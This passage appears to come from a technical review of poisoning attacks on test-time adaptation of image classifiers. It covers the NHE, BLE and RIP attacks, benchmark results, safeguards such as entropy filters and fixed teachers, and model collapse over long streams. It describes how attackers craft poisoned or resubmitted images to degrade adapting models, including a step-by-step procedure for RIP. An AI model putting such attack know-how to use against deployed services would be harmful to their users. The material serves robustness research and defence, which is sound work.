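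Su and colleagues justify this with learning theory, arguing that if poisoned and benign images have the same distribution, the attacker's loss on the poison should carry over to the benign images. But if the features matched all the way through the network, the model would classify the poison mostly correctly, as it does the clean originals. The penalty can only make the poison resemble normal images in the earlier layers while the later layers still produce the wrong prediction. The argument is better read as a rule of thumb: if a model learns a mistake on familiar-looking features, it will repeat it on other images with those features.

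### Two attack objectives

The notch high entropy attack (NHE) is for methods that learn from every image they receive, such as TENT and RPL. TePA simply maximises entropy, which does not guarantee a wrong pseudo-label, because the true class keeps as much probability as any other. NHE tries to give the true class $y$ no probability at all and to spread the rest evenly over the other $K-1$ classes:

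$$\mathcal L^{NHE}(\tilde x)=-\sum_{k\neq y}\frac{1}{K-1}\log h_k(\tilde x)$$

Su and colleagues attribute the NHE attack's strength to the large gradients that uncertain images cause, but TENT's gradient formula, $p_k(\log p_k+H)$, doesn't support that explanation. A perfect NHE image would give each of the nine wrong classes in CIFAR-10 a probability of 1/9, and the gradient would be zero for every class, as it is for a completely undecided prediction. An image that falls slightly short does change the model. If the true class has a probability of 0.01 and the others have 0.11 each, the entropy is 2.23, and TENT's step lowers the score of the true class by 0.024 (times the learning rate) and raises each wrong class by 0.003, training the model to rule out the right answer. These changes are small, but with Adam they could add up if their direction is consistent. The experiments do not isolate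 this mechanism.

NHE is not meant to get past a defence. A method that skips uncertain images will skip this poison too.

The balanced low entropy attack (BLE) is meant to get past such filters by making the surrogate confident in a wrong class, so that the image has low entropy and passes an entropy threshold. The standard way to make an adversarial example, maximising the cross-entropy of the true label (MaxCE), also produces confident mistakes, but Su and colleagues found that it tends to send images to the same class. Some adaptation methods, including EATA and ROID, down-weight images when their predictions are concentrated in a few classes, so they would give that poison less weight.

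BLE spreads its mistakes evenly by assigning a different wrong class $m(y)$ to every true class and minimising $-\log h_{m(y)}(\tilde x)$. The attacker keeps a running count of how often the surrogate mistakes each class for another and chooses an assignment that follows the strongest confusions. For example, it might assign "dog" to cats, "horse" to dogs and "car" to trucks. This balance seems to matter a great deal. When Su's team gave MaxCE the same surrogate and feature penalty, it raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C only to 23.61%, against 54.07% for BLE.

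### Benign error on CIFAR-10-C

In the experiments, a model goes through all 15 corruptions in sequence without a reset. Su and colleagues attacked TENT, RPL, CoTTA and four other methods. EATA and SAR skip uncertain images. ROID weights each image by how certain and how diverse the predictions are, and keeps mixing the source weights back into the model. TTAC updates the whole feature extractor so that the features of test images match stored statistics of the training data.

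The table gives the error (%) on benign images when poisoned batches arrive at regular intervals and make up half of the stream. The last column shows the worst result from seven attacks, including adapted versions of DIA and TePA. The source model without adaptation had an error of 43.81%.

| Method | No attack | BLE | NHE | Worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.72 | 54.07 | 73.86 | 73.86 |
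| RPL | 21.00 | 51.99 | 72.40 | 72.40 |
| EATA | 18.03 | 45.20 | 29.73 | 45.20 |
| TTAC | 17.41 | 34.00 | 18.67 | 34.00 |
| SAR | 18.94 | 26.80 | 24.56 | 26.80 |
| ROID | 16.37 | 19.06 | 17.00 | 19.12 |
| CoTTA | 16.46 | 18.12 | 17.54 | 18.34 |

Under attack, TENT and RPL performed far worse than a model that had never adapted, and EATA performed slightly worse. As designed, NHE did the most harm to the two methods that learn from every image, and BLE did more harm than NHE to the rest. EATA's filter held NHE to 29.73% but let BLE through.

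An older method for poisoning training data harmed both CoTTA and ROID more than either new objective did, but only by a fraction of a point. The older method makes the model confidently predict the next class in the list.

Su and colleagues' definitions put poisoned and benign images in the same batch, but their appendix describes placing the poison between benign batches. If the experiments followed the appendix, the benign images were normalised with clean statistics, and the harm must have come through the weights the model carried forward. TENT's 73.86% would then show how badly a long series of poisoned updates can affect later users, which neither the DIA nor the FCA experiments measured.

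### CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C

On CIFAR-100-C, TENT had an error of 60.25% over a stream of only benign images, against 46.23% for the unadapted source model. TENT's own instability therefore added about 14 points of error without any attack. NHE added about 32 more, raising the error to 92.08%.

Some of the attacks helped TENT on this set. MaxCE reduced TENT's error to 42.36%, and the next-class attack reduced it to 33.87%, close to the best methods. Su and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the poison replaced harmful updates on benign images, or its evenly spread labels stopped TENT from drifting towards a few classes.

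SAR lost most of its apparent resistance on CIFAR-100-C, where NHE raised its error from 31.62% to 56.09%. CoTTA's error rose from 32.13% to 32.81% at worst, and ROID's from 29.11% to 32.27%.

The results on ImageNet-C, where the source model's error was 82.08%, look different again. These figures are for poison at regular intervals:

| Method | No attack | MaxCE | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
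| TENT | 63.49 | 62.64 | 68.04 | 78.03 |
| SAR | 61.26 | 61.66 | 64.31 | 72.58 |
| CoTTA | 63.02 | 68.83 | 66.40 | 63.84 |
| ROID | 53.42 | 59.89 | 57.10 | 57.72 |

MaxCE, the simplest of the three attacks, raised the error of both CoTTA and ROID by about 6 points on ImageNet-C. When the same amount of poison arrived in concentrated bursts, MaxCE raised CoTTA's error from 62.51% to 72.39%. CoTTA's near-immunity on the CIFAR sets therefore does not extend to ImageNet-C. But every attacked method still beat the source model there, so an operator who expected this attack would have been better off adapting.

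### Half the stream, a fifth, a tenth

Poisoning half the stream fits poorly with the aim of a realistic test. Su and colleagues also tried smaller shares of poison on CIFAR-10-C. The table gives the benign error, in percent, under the most effective attack against each method.

| Poisoned share | TENT (NHE) | EATA (BLE) | SAR (BLE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.20 | 22.20 | 19.90 |
| 20% | 62.19 | 28.29 | 21.30 |
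| 50% | 73.86 | 45.20 | 26.80 |

Their conclusion that both attacks are effective regardless of the share holds for NHE against TENT, where it nearly doubled the error at 10%, but it is overstated for the other cases. At 10%, EATA's error was only about 4 points above its level without an attack, and SAR's was 1 point above. BLE barely raised TENT's error at that share (22.44%, against 20.72% without an attack).

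These are still a lot of images. If the stream was the standard one, with 10,000 images for each of the 15 corruptions, poisoning a tenth of it takes 15,000 images and poisoning half takes 75,000. Perry's attack reduced a different kind of model to guessing with about 1,000 images.

Delivering the poison in bursts rather than at regular intervals made little difference overall. Su's team report that bursts generally do more harm and suggest that consecutive poisoned updates mislead the model more, but the effect was uneven. On CIFAR-10-C, bursts raised EATA's error under BLE from 45.20% to 50.97% and CoTTA's under NHE from 17.54% to 20.86%, the highest error CoTTA reached on that set, but lowered RPL's error under BLE from 51.99% to 46.66%.

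### Which safeguards blocked the poison

To find out why some methods held up, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation and added safeguards one at a time, on CIFAR-10-C. With a strict entropy threshold of $0.05\log K$ and ten classes, the model learned only from images on which it was at least about 97.5% sure (if one other class held the remaining probability). The altered copies of each image and the random restoration of 1% of the weights came from CoTTA. The weight averaging used a momentum of 0.999. The figures are benign errors in percent.

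| Safeguards | BLE | NHE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 73.86 |
| Entropy threshold | 46.24 | 35.86 |
| Threshold and altered copies | 24.01 | 20.05 |
| Threshold, copies and weight averaging | 20.22 | 19.76 |
| All of these and random restoration | 20.41 | 20.30 |
| Random restoration only | 29.68 | 50.68 |

The threshold removed much of the harm from NHE but little from BLE, as expected from their designs. Altering the images helped most against BLE, roughly halving the remaining error. This makes sense because the noise depends on exact pixel values, which changes to colour, position and sharpness disturb.

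Averaging the weights helped little, but Su's team added it after other safeguards had already brought the error close to TENT's error without an attack, so there was almost nothing left to remove. The same applies to random restoration, which cut BLE's error from 54.07% to 29.68% when it was the only safeguard. The test shows that several combinations of safeguards work, but not which safeguards contribute most. Su's team also report only errors under attack, so how much accuracy the safeguards lose on an ordinary stream remains unknown.

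CoTTA may also have resisted the attack partly because its teacher changes slowly. With batches of 200, a stream of 150,000 images gives 750 updates, barely more than the 700 or so that a teacher with a momentum of 0.999 needs to move halfway towards a changed student. An attack several times as long might have moved the teacher further. CoTTA can also deteriorate over a long run without an attacker. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that when CIFAR-10-C was repeated 100 times, CoTTA's accuracy eventually fell below that of a rival technique, even with a momentum of 0.9999.

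### How far "more robust than believed" holds

Su and colleagues write in their abstract that their benchmarks of existing attacks "reveal that the TTA methods are more robust than previously believed". This claim is fair for the older attacks. Under the RTTDP rules on CIFAR-10-C, DIA raised the average error of the seven methods from 18.28% to 20.05%, and TePA raised it to 21.73%.

The comparison with TePA is slightly uneven because the adapted version crafts its noise on the source model itself, which the original attacker did not have. Su's team also report that TePA's published code trains its surrogate on CIFAR-10's training images, whereas Cong and colleagues describe a surrogate trained on separate images from ImageNet. If the original experiments used this code, it was easier for TePA's noise to transfer to the target model than Cong's paper suggests.

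The claim does not hold for TTA in general, because it fails for TENT and RPL. An attacker who obeyed all three rules raised their error above 70% on CIFAR-10-C and above 90% on CIFAR-100-C. With a fifth of the stream poisoned, NHE raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C to 62.19%, whereas DIA, with insider access and a fifth of the batch poisoned, had raised it to 27.0%. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, partly because DIA was tested on milder corruption, but they don't support the idea that realistic rules make TENT safe. EATA's results are mixed, since it resisted the older attacks but its error rose 27 points under BLE.

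The claim holds best for CoTTA and ROID, but no attack in the study was designed against them. Neither NHE nor BLE accounts for the altered copies or the averaged weights, although an attacker who knew about these safeguards could build them into the surrogate. CoTTA and ROID therefore resisted these seven attacks, but the results do not set an upper limit on the harm an attacker can do.

Most newer methods have no such record. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, observes that benchmarks for continual adaptation still mainly cover natural corruptions and domain changes, and lists resistance to adversarial inputs as a problem for future research. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that wraps around an existing method, for use when an attacker mixes adversarial images into the stream.

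### Attackers who have only the starting weights

The distilled surrogate requires a service that returns probabilities. Su and colleagues also tested an attacker who never updates the surrogate and works from the source weights alone. Against TENT, this attacker still raised the error on CIFAR-10-C to 63.00% using NHE without the feature penalty, compared with 73.86% for the full attack and 73.62% for a white-box attacker. Adding the penalty weakened this attack, lowering the error to 37.27%.

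Access to the model's outputs helped the attacker much more against EATA, which filters its inputs, than against TENT. BLE with the penalty raised EATA's error to 23.28% when the attacker used only the source weights, 45.20% with the distilled surrogate, and 52.32% with the current weights. Returning only the winning class would make distillation harder and might block most of this attack on a service that uses EATA, but it would do little to protect one that uses TENT.

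In the federated setting of *FedPoisonTTP*, a distilled surrogate did more harm on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

The triggered attack by Nguyen and Nguyen also starts from the source weights and does not require the service's answers, or even knowledge of which adaptation method it runs. On CIFAR-10-C, with a faint wave pattern as the trigger, it forced the chosen label on 90.21% of triggered images under EATA and 95.90% under SAR. Both methods' filters missed the poisoned images, which had lower entropy than the benign ones. With MedBN's median-based normalisation, about 80% of triggered images still received the attacker's label. Nguyen and Nguyen argue that MedBN mainly works by hiding the gradient, because the median does not respond to small changes in the other values. An attacker can avoid this by optimising the noise on the original network, which uses ordinary batch normalisation.

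Under CoTTA, the success rate was only about 13%, against 3% with no attack. It rose to about 41% when the attacker made the easy change of blurring, cropping or flipping the poisoned images before sending them. Nguyen and Nguyen credit the initial resistance to CoTTA's averaged weights. This explanation seems doubtful because the attack works mainly through the batch statistics, which the averaging does not protect. CoTTA's use of altered copies of the images may explain more, since noise that survives the attacker's blurring and cropping is more likely to survive CoTTA's alterations.

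### Error during the attack, and after it

Su and colleagues measured error on the benign images in the poisoned stream during the attack. They did not stop the attack and measure again after feeding the model clean data, so their results do not show whether even the worst damage would have lasted.

TENT's average error under NHE was 74.93% with poison in bursts and 73.86% with regular poison. If the damage faded within a few benign batches, the average should be lower with bursts, because more benign images would arrive well after the nearest poison. The higher error suggests that the harm to TENT lasts for more than a few batches, but the average does not show how many. Cong and colleagues called recovery "inevitable" for their attacks, but their TENT model had lost about 7 points to the poison, compared with 54 here. A model that learns from its own predictions has far fewer correct ones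 to learn from when three quarters of them are wrong.

*Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model* (2025) does include a recovery test, but on a different kind of model. Open-world test-time training handles streams that also contain images from none of the model's classes. It separates these from the known classes by their features and learns from both groups. The attacker, who sees only the model's answers, starts with images that the model already gets wrong and changes them in small random steps, using each answer to decide whether to keep the latest change. Because the model keeps adapting during this search, the attacker's queries themselves poison it.

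After 100 queries, accuracy on snowy CIFAR-10 pictures mixed with handwritten digits fell from 88% to 24%. Each query seems to be a whole batch of 256 images, in which case the attack took about 25,600 images, some of them clean. The model then received about 80 batches of clean data, after which accuracy returned to 86% on foggy pictures but fell further on snowy ones, to 5%. That is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the model apparently kept deteriorating on clean images. Most of the other combinations did not recover much either. *Research on the robustness of the open-world test-time training model* compares this with TePA, whose victims recovered, but leaves the failure to recover for further verification. The attacked model sets aside unknown images, which TENT and CoTTA do not do, so the result may not carry over to them.

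## Collapse over long streams with no attacker

The open-world model kept getting worse on clean images after the attack stopped, but some adapting models also get worse without an attack. Over a long enough stream, their accuracy can fall to chance, so showing that an attack caused lasting harm requires comparing the attacked model with an unattacked one over time.

### Two meanings of collapse

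Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define model collapse through the classes a model predicts. With $Y_t$ as the true label at step $t$ and $\hat Y_t$ as the predicted one, a model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is a non-empty set of classes $\tilde{\mathcal Y}$ for which

$$\Pr\{Y_t\in\tilde{\mathcal Y}\}>0\quad\text{but}\quad\lim_{t\to\tau}\Pr\{\hat Y_t\in\tilde{\mathcal Y}\}=0$$

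The classes still occur in the stream, but the model no longer predicts them. The claim that only a full reset can fix this accompanies the definition but doesn't follow from it.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) use "collapse" differently in *RDumb*, for any adapting model whose accuracy has fallen below that of the source model. A model that has lost one class out of a thousand has collapsed in the first sense but may still beat the source model, while a model that confuses all classes evenly may have fallen below the source model without losing any class. Below, "model collapse" keeps the first meaning.

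### How two classes merge

Hoang and colleagues study the loss of a class in a very simple classifier. Each input is a single number $x$. Inputs of class 0 follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_0$, those of class 1 follow one with mean $\mu_1$, and the classes make up shares $p_0$ and $p_1$ of the stream. The classifier stores a mean and a variance for each class, begins with the correct values, and gives each input the label under which it is more likely. It then treats its own answers as the truth. If $\bar x_y$ is the average of the new inputs it has labelled $y$, it moves the stored mean of that class towards this average at a rate $\alpha$:

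$$\hat\mu_y\leftarrow\hat\mu_y+\alpha\,(\bar x_y-\hat\mu_y)$$

The variance follows the same rule. If the classifier never predicts a class, that class keeps its old values, and no data in the stream can correct them.

To imitate the mistakes that a difficult stream causes, Hoang and colleagues flip some correct answers from 1 to 0. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the share of inputs labelled 0 that belong to class 1. They call this the false negative rate, though that term usually means the share of class-1 inputs labelled 0. No class-0 input gets the label 1 in their analysis, so the share of the stream labelled 0 is $p_0/(1-\epsilon_t)$, which reaches 100% when $\epsilon_t=p_1$.

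The stored mean of class 0 moves towards $(1-\epsilon_t)\mu_0+\epsilon_t\mu_1$. With $\mu_0=0$, $\mu_1=2$, equal shares and a constant $\epsilon$ of 10%, it settles at 0.2 and stays there, so a steady rate of mistakes does limited harm. Collapse requires a rising one. If $d_t$ is the expected distance from the stored mean of class 0 to $\mu_1$, then

$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le\alpha\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1|-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right)$$

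and the distance must shrink whenever $\epsilon_t>1-d_{t-1}/|\mu_0-\mu_1|$. When the mean is at 0.2, the threshold is 10%, and at 0.5 it is 25%. A displaced mean can also attract more class-1 inputs, which would raise $\epsilon_t$ in turn. At the end of this process, class 0 covers the entire stream, with a mean of 1 and (for unit variances) a variance of 2. In a simulation with 6,000 inputs, flipping 10% of the correct class-1 answers was enough to merge the two classes, while an undisturbed classifier stayed accurate.

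The analysis explains how classes merge, but not why the merger should be permanent. It takes the rising error rate as given and assumes that class 1's own mean and variance stay correct throughout. If the forced mistakes stopped at the end, a classifier choosing the likelier label would again answer 1 for about 80% of class-1 inputs. (The same three researchers later extended this classifier to study collapse that an attacker induces on purpose.)

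### What can bring a lost class back

The classes in a neural network share its weights rather than each having a separate stored mean, and whether a lost class returns depends on the gradient. Suppose TENT receives an image of a class it has nearly forgotten, and assigns a probability of 90% to a wrong class, 2% to the right one and 1% to each of the other eight. TENT's gradient formula then raises the score of the wrong class by 0.39 and lowers the score of the right one by 0.07, both times the learning rate. The formula lowers the score of any class whose probability is below $e^{-H}$, here 58%. The right class can recover only if updates on other images happen to move the shared weights in its favour.

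A model can still collapse when it learns from a mean teacher. The student's score for class $c$ changes in proportion to $y'_c-\hat y_c$, the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher has also forgotten the class, $y'_c$ is close to zero and the teacher's predictions cannot help the student relearn it.

One way to pull the adapted model towards the source model, regardless of its current predictions, is to act on the weights. ROID mixes the source weights into the current ones at every step, CoTTA restores a random few weights to their source values, and other methods penalise the squared distance $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$. These methods limit the distance from the source weights, but a class may already be lost within that limit. For example, if every update moves a weight by $u$ in the same direction and mixing removes a fraction $m$ of the deviation each time, the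 weight settles about $u/m$ from its source value.

The other kind acts on the predictions. Hoang and colleagues add an anchor loss, the cross-entropy between the source model's probabilities $s_c$ and the adapted model's probabilities $p_c$. This loss changes each score in proportion to $s_c-p_c$. If the source model still gives the right class 60% in the example above, the anchor raises its score by 0.58. This works only on images that the source model recognises to some extent. A full reset avoids that limitation by restoring everything.

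### Resetting every 1,000 batches

By 2023, researchers knew that TENT deteriorates over long streams and had proposed several methods to prevent it. Press and colleagues argued that the usual tests were too short to show whether these methods worked. They built a longer test from ImageNet pictures, called CCC (Continuously Changing Corruptions), with 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, and over the stream one grows as the other fades. Their severities are chosen to keep the difficulty constant for an unadapted network.

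On the medium level of CCC, the source model, a ResNet-50, classified 17.3% of images correctly. TENT scored 1.4% and CoTTA 7.7%, while recomputing the normalisation statistics for each batch, with no learning, gave 27.9%. Of the seven learning methods tested, only EATA stayed above the source model, at 35.4%. When the source model was a vision transformer, EATA also fell below it (38.5% against 42.0%).

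The paper's own method, RDumb, uses EATA's loss without its weight penalty and restores the source weights after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. It reached 38.9% accuracy, higher than any of the elaborate methods. On a separate set of corruptions, accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000. The interval can be short because the model reaches its best accuracy about 200 batches, or 12,500 images, after starting from the source weights.

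Press and colleagues also showed that entropy minimisation can ruin a model after first improving it. Their toy model has one normalisation layer and one linear layer, and separates two classes in the plane. When the new data contain strong noise nearly at right angles to the direction that separates the classes, adaptation first aligns the model with that direction, which raises accuracy, then shifts it towards the noise, where its predictions can be confident but wrong. The model's weights keep growing, as they did in a ResNet-50 on CCC. In the ResNet-50, the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed, so an operator could not rely on it as a warning.

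### Twenty visits to the same corruptions

Hoang and colleagues repeated the 15 corruptions of the standard test sets 20 times. They also ordered the images so that a few classes dominate at any moment, as when a camera films mostly cars in one hour and mostly pedestrians in the next. The table below gives error rates in percent. RoTTA is a mean-teacher method that learns from a small memory of images balanced across classes, and TRIBE adds the frozen source model as a third network.

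| Method | CIFAR-10-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 | ImageNet-C, visit 1 | Visit 10 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 43.5 | 43.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 98.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| EATA | 81.6 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 60.4 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 24.6 | 54.1 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 96.6 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 15.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 63.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 31.1 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
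| PeTTA | 24.3 | 22.8 | 23.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 60.2 |

RoTTA is the clearest case of gradual collapse, since it began well on both sets. By the last visit on CIFAR-10-C, it classified almost every animal as a deer and labelled vehicles as airplanes. Classes with similar features in the source model tended to merge, as the two-Gaussian classifier would suggest. CoTTA failed for a different reason. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was already 82.2% during the first visit, because it computes its normalisation statistics from each batch, and these are misleading when a batch contains mostly one or two classes.

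PeTTA (persistent TTA) is Hoang and colleagues' remedy. It keeps a running mean of the last-layer features for each predicted class and measures how far this has moved from the source model's mean for that class, as a squared distance $D^2$ scaled by the spread of the features. The alarm value $\gamma=1-e^{-D^2}$, averaged over the classes predicted in the current batch, then sets two quantities:

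$$\lambda_t=\bar\gamma_t\,\lambda_0,\qquad \alpha_t=(1-\bar\gamma_t)\,\alpha_0$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the strength of the pull towards the source weights and $\alpha_t$ is the weight given to the student in each teacher update. At $D^2=1$, the alarm is 0.63, which sets the pull to 63% of its maximum and slows the teacher's updates to 37% of their normal rate. PeTTA also uses the anchor loss and a balanced memory of 64 images. A class that has vanished from the predictions does not count towards the alarm, so the alarm has to detect the collapse from the class that absorbed it.

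On CIFAR-10-C, the anchor loss and the alarm each worked nearly as well alone as in the full method. With neither, the average error over the 20 visits was 42.6%, and adding a fixed weight penalty reduced it only to 42.0% at best. The error was 25.4% with the anchor loss alone, 23.9% with the two alarm-driven settings alone, and 22.8% with the full method. Combining them helped more on ImageNet-C, where the error was 68.1% with the anchor loss alone, 75.7% with the alarm-driven settings alone, and 60.5% with the full method.

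The comparison with RDumb may be unfair. Hoang and colleagues describe it as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset after every 1,000 batches, which is 64 times as many images. A model that needs 12,500 images to adapt would never finish adapting if it were reset every 1,000. Results for PeTTA on CCC also vary between laboratories. Hoang and colleagues report an accuracy of about 36%, compared with 17% for the source model. Two 2026 replications on the medium level got 22.6% and 13.4%, the latter below the source model.

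### A teacher that never moves

The lower of those replications comes from *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, whose main subject is the mean teacher. Many methods rely on it for stability, but averaging only delays an error. If $u_j$ is the student's update at step $j$, nothing restores any weights, and $\beta$ is the teacher's momentum, then after $n$ steps the teacher is at

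$$\theta'_n=\theta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(1-\beta^{\,n-j+1}\big)\,u_j$$

With $\beta=0.999$, only 0.1% of a harmful update reaches the teacher at first, but eventually all of it does, whether or not the update was poisoned. The teacher then produces worse pseudo-labels, which cause further harmful updates.

The proposed alternative is $\beta=1$, which keeps the teacher at the source weights permanently. Like the anchor loss, this teacher keeps reintroducing classes that the student has forgotten. The student, which now makes the final predictions, can still improve on the teacher because it is trained to match the teacher's output while the two networks see differently altered copies of each image. The table shows accuracy in percent with batches of 64, over 20 repetitions of the two standard sets and one run of CCC. AdaContrast trains the network to give similar features to altered copies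 of one image.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Statistics recomputed per batch | 79.1 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| TENT | 20.1 | 11.1 | 1.2 |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 56.0 | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 26.3 |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 81.8 | 18.8 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 23.6 |
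| RoTTA, averaged teacher | 82.3 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7 | 32.9 | 21.7 |

The fixed teacher prevented every severe failure here, but it held CoTTA back on ImageNet-C by 17 points. That advantage of the averaged teacher may not last, since over 100 repetitions even a slower-moving one fell well below the fixed one. CoTTA's random restoration evidently does not guarantee stability either, since its average fell below the source model on CCC. (These runs used one altered copy of each image instead of 32, which reportedly made little difference.)

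On CCC, all the fixed-teacher methods did worse than simply recomputing the statistics, a method that cannot collapse over time.

### Why 256 batches showed no collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found no sign of collapse when they ran TENT without a reset for 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. The stream cycled through six corruptions in blocks of 32 batches, so Gaussian noise and motion blur each appeared twice. Between the first and second appearance, TENT's accuracy rose from 74.37% to 76.37% on the noise and from 86.52% to 86.67% on the blur. The images were probably the same both times, because recomputed statistics gave identical accuracy, so TENT may have benefited from having already trained on them.

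This seems to conflict with the 20.1% in the table above, since both experiments used Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and both source models scored 56.5% at that level. But the longer experiment made about 47,000 updates, over 180 times as many as the other. Guha Majumdar and Saha limit their finding to the length they tested. Their percentages are consistent with batches of 64 images, which would make the entire stream about 16,000 images, roughly a ninth of one pass through the 15 corruptions.

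Their version of EATA was also stable, but only because it hardly learned. EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between its prediction and the average of earlier predictions is above 0.05. With ten equally common classes, a fully confident prediction has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{10}\approx0.32$ to that average, so the filter rejects nearly everything. With a thousand classes the similarity is 0.03, and the filter works as intended.

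Not every difference between results is due to stream length. Press and colleagues report that TENT did not collapse on CIFAR-10-C even after 100 million images, far more than in the run that ended at 20.1%. Their main experiments used plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.00025. If they kept those settings for CIFAR, step size is a likely cause of the difference, since Adam's steps do not shrink along with the gradients. Step size does matter for CoTTA. In the 2026 teacher experiments, raising the learning rate tenfold reduced its accuracy on repeated CIFAR-10-C from 56.0% to 10.3%, about chance level.

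The order of the images also matters. CoTTA's error averaged 99.5% over 20 visits to ImageNet-C when a few classes dominated each batch, and 47.2% over 20 repetitions in the teacher experiments, which did not group classes this way.

These results suggest that a recovery test after an attack on TENT can safely run for a few hundred clean batches of shuffled CIFAR-10-C images, because an unpoisoned model should stay stable for that long. After tens of thousands of batches, the unpoisoned model may also have failed, which makes it hard to measure how much of the damage the poison caused.

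### What a reset costs

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested how resets affect accuracy on four hard ImageNet-C corruptions repeated 20 times. Without resets, ROID improved from 35.3% accuracy on the first visit to 38.0% on the last, and averaged 38.0% over all 20 visits. With RDumb's periodic resets, it went from 35.6% to 35.8% and averaged 37.2%. Lim and colleagues argue that full resets throw away knowledge the model could have used later, which matters when the same corruptions return. Each reset also causes a sudden drop in accuracy. If re-adapting takes 200 batches, a model that resets every 1,000 batches spends a fifth of its time below its best.

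Their alternative resets only when the predictions become unusually concentrated. For each batch it averages the raw scores over the images, turns them into probabilities $\hat p_c$, and computes

$$\mathcal C_t=\sum_c\hat p_c\log\hat p_c$$

which is highest when one class dominates. If $\mathcal C_t$ exceeds its own running average, the method restores the layers nearest the output, and more of them the larger the excess. Lim and colleagues chose this order because errors from wrong labels tend to appear first near the output. A further penalty draws important weights back towards averages saved before earlier resets. With this scheme ROID rose from 35.7% on the first visit to 43.0% on the last. On the hardest level of CCC it scored 22.2%, against 15.4% with periodic resets and 12.5% with none. They tuned the settings on a small part of that same level, which may flatter the result there,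 but the method also gained 1.5 to 2.3 points on the two easier ones.

Resets limit how long poison can act, but an attacker can send more after each one. RDumb's interval of 1,000 batches is long enough for an attack like TePA, which lowered TENT's accuracy by about 7 points in 40 batches. The RTTDP stream that raised TENT's error to 73.86% had about 750 updates, so it would have ended before the first reset.

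Lim and colleagues' trigger could respond sooner, but they tested it on natural corruptions, not on poison. An attack such as BLE, which spreads its mistakes evenly over the classes, might not raise the concentration of predictions enough to cause a reset. An attacker could also submit many images that the model assigns to one class, forcing resets that deprive other users of the benefit of adaptation. If a method recovers knowledge after a reset from saved averages of its adapted weights, as this one does, it could also restore the effects of any poison that entered those averages.

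## The RIP attack: resubmitting images the model gets wrong

An adapting model can stop recognizing a class when it repeatedly trains on its own wrong predictions. On an ordinary stream these mistakes occur by chance, but an attacker can also collect them. Hoang and colleagues published such an attack, Reusing of Incorrect Prediction (RIP), in December 2024. The attacker submits images, sees which ones the model misclassifies, and submits those again. RIP requires no access to the model's weights and does not alter the images.

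### Building each batch from earlier mistakes

The attacker starts with a set of labelled images and picks one victim class, for example dogs. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker submits a batch, and the service returns a label for every image and updates the model.
2. The attacker compares the answers with the true labels and adds each misclassified dog to a collection.
3. The attacker fills the next batch from this collection.

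The labels are easy to get because the attacker needs images of only one class, such as dogs. The model must misclassify some of them, so the attacker uses images unlike the training data, such as noisy or foggy ones. Hiding the model's probabilities would hamper the distilled surrogate of Su and colleagues, but it doesn't stop this attack, which uses only the predicted label.

Hoang and colleagues call RIP the first black-box attack on continual adaptation. They class TePA as white-box and say it requires, among other things, the model's parameters and other users' images, but Cong and colleagues describe an attacker who has neither. Perry's attacker, who turned training images on their side, also worked without the model's weights or answers. RIP appears to be first in a narrower sense, as an attack on an adapting classifier in which the attacker's only feedback is the model's answers.

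Hoang and colleagues point out that a detector of adversarial noise would find nothing in these images. But a service that compared uploads could spot exact duplicates. CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 images per class for each corruption, and the attack submits 32,000 images in total, so if all of them showed the victim class, each picture was submitted at least 32 times on average. An attacker could avoid exact duplicates by cropping each copy slightly or taking more photographs.

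### How a wrong answer spreads

Many recent adaptation methods train on copies of each image altered by random flips, small rotations and colour changes. The assumption behind this augmentation is that the changes preserve the image's content, so the model should give every copy the same answer. If $p$ is the pseudo-label, a probability for each class, and $\tilde q$ is the model's prediction for an altered copy, one gradient step on the usual cross-entropy loss changes the score of class $c$ on that copy in proportion to $p_c-\tilde q_c$.

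Suppose the model classifies a picture of a dog as a cat, giving cat 60% and dog 30%, but classifies a flipped copy correctly, giving cat 30% and dog 60%. The step raises the cat score on the flipped copy by 0.3 times the learning rate and lowers the dog score by the same amount, so the model unlearns a correct answer. If the image is not augmented and the same weights produce the target and the prediction, $p$ and $q$ are equal and this loss has no gradient. Much of what the model learns from such an image, including the mistake, therefore comes from augmentation.

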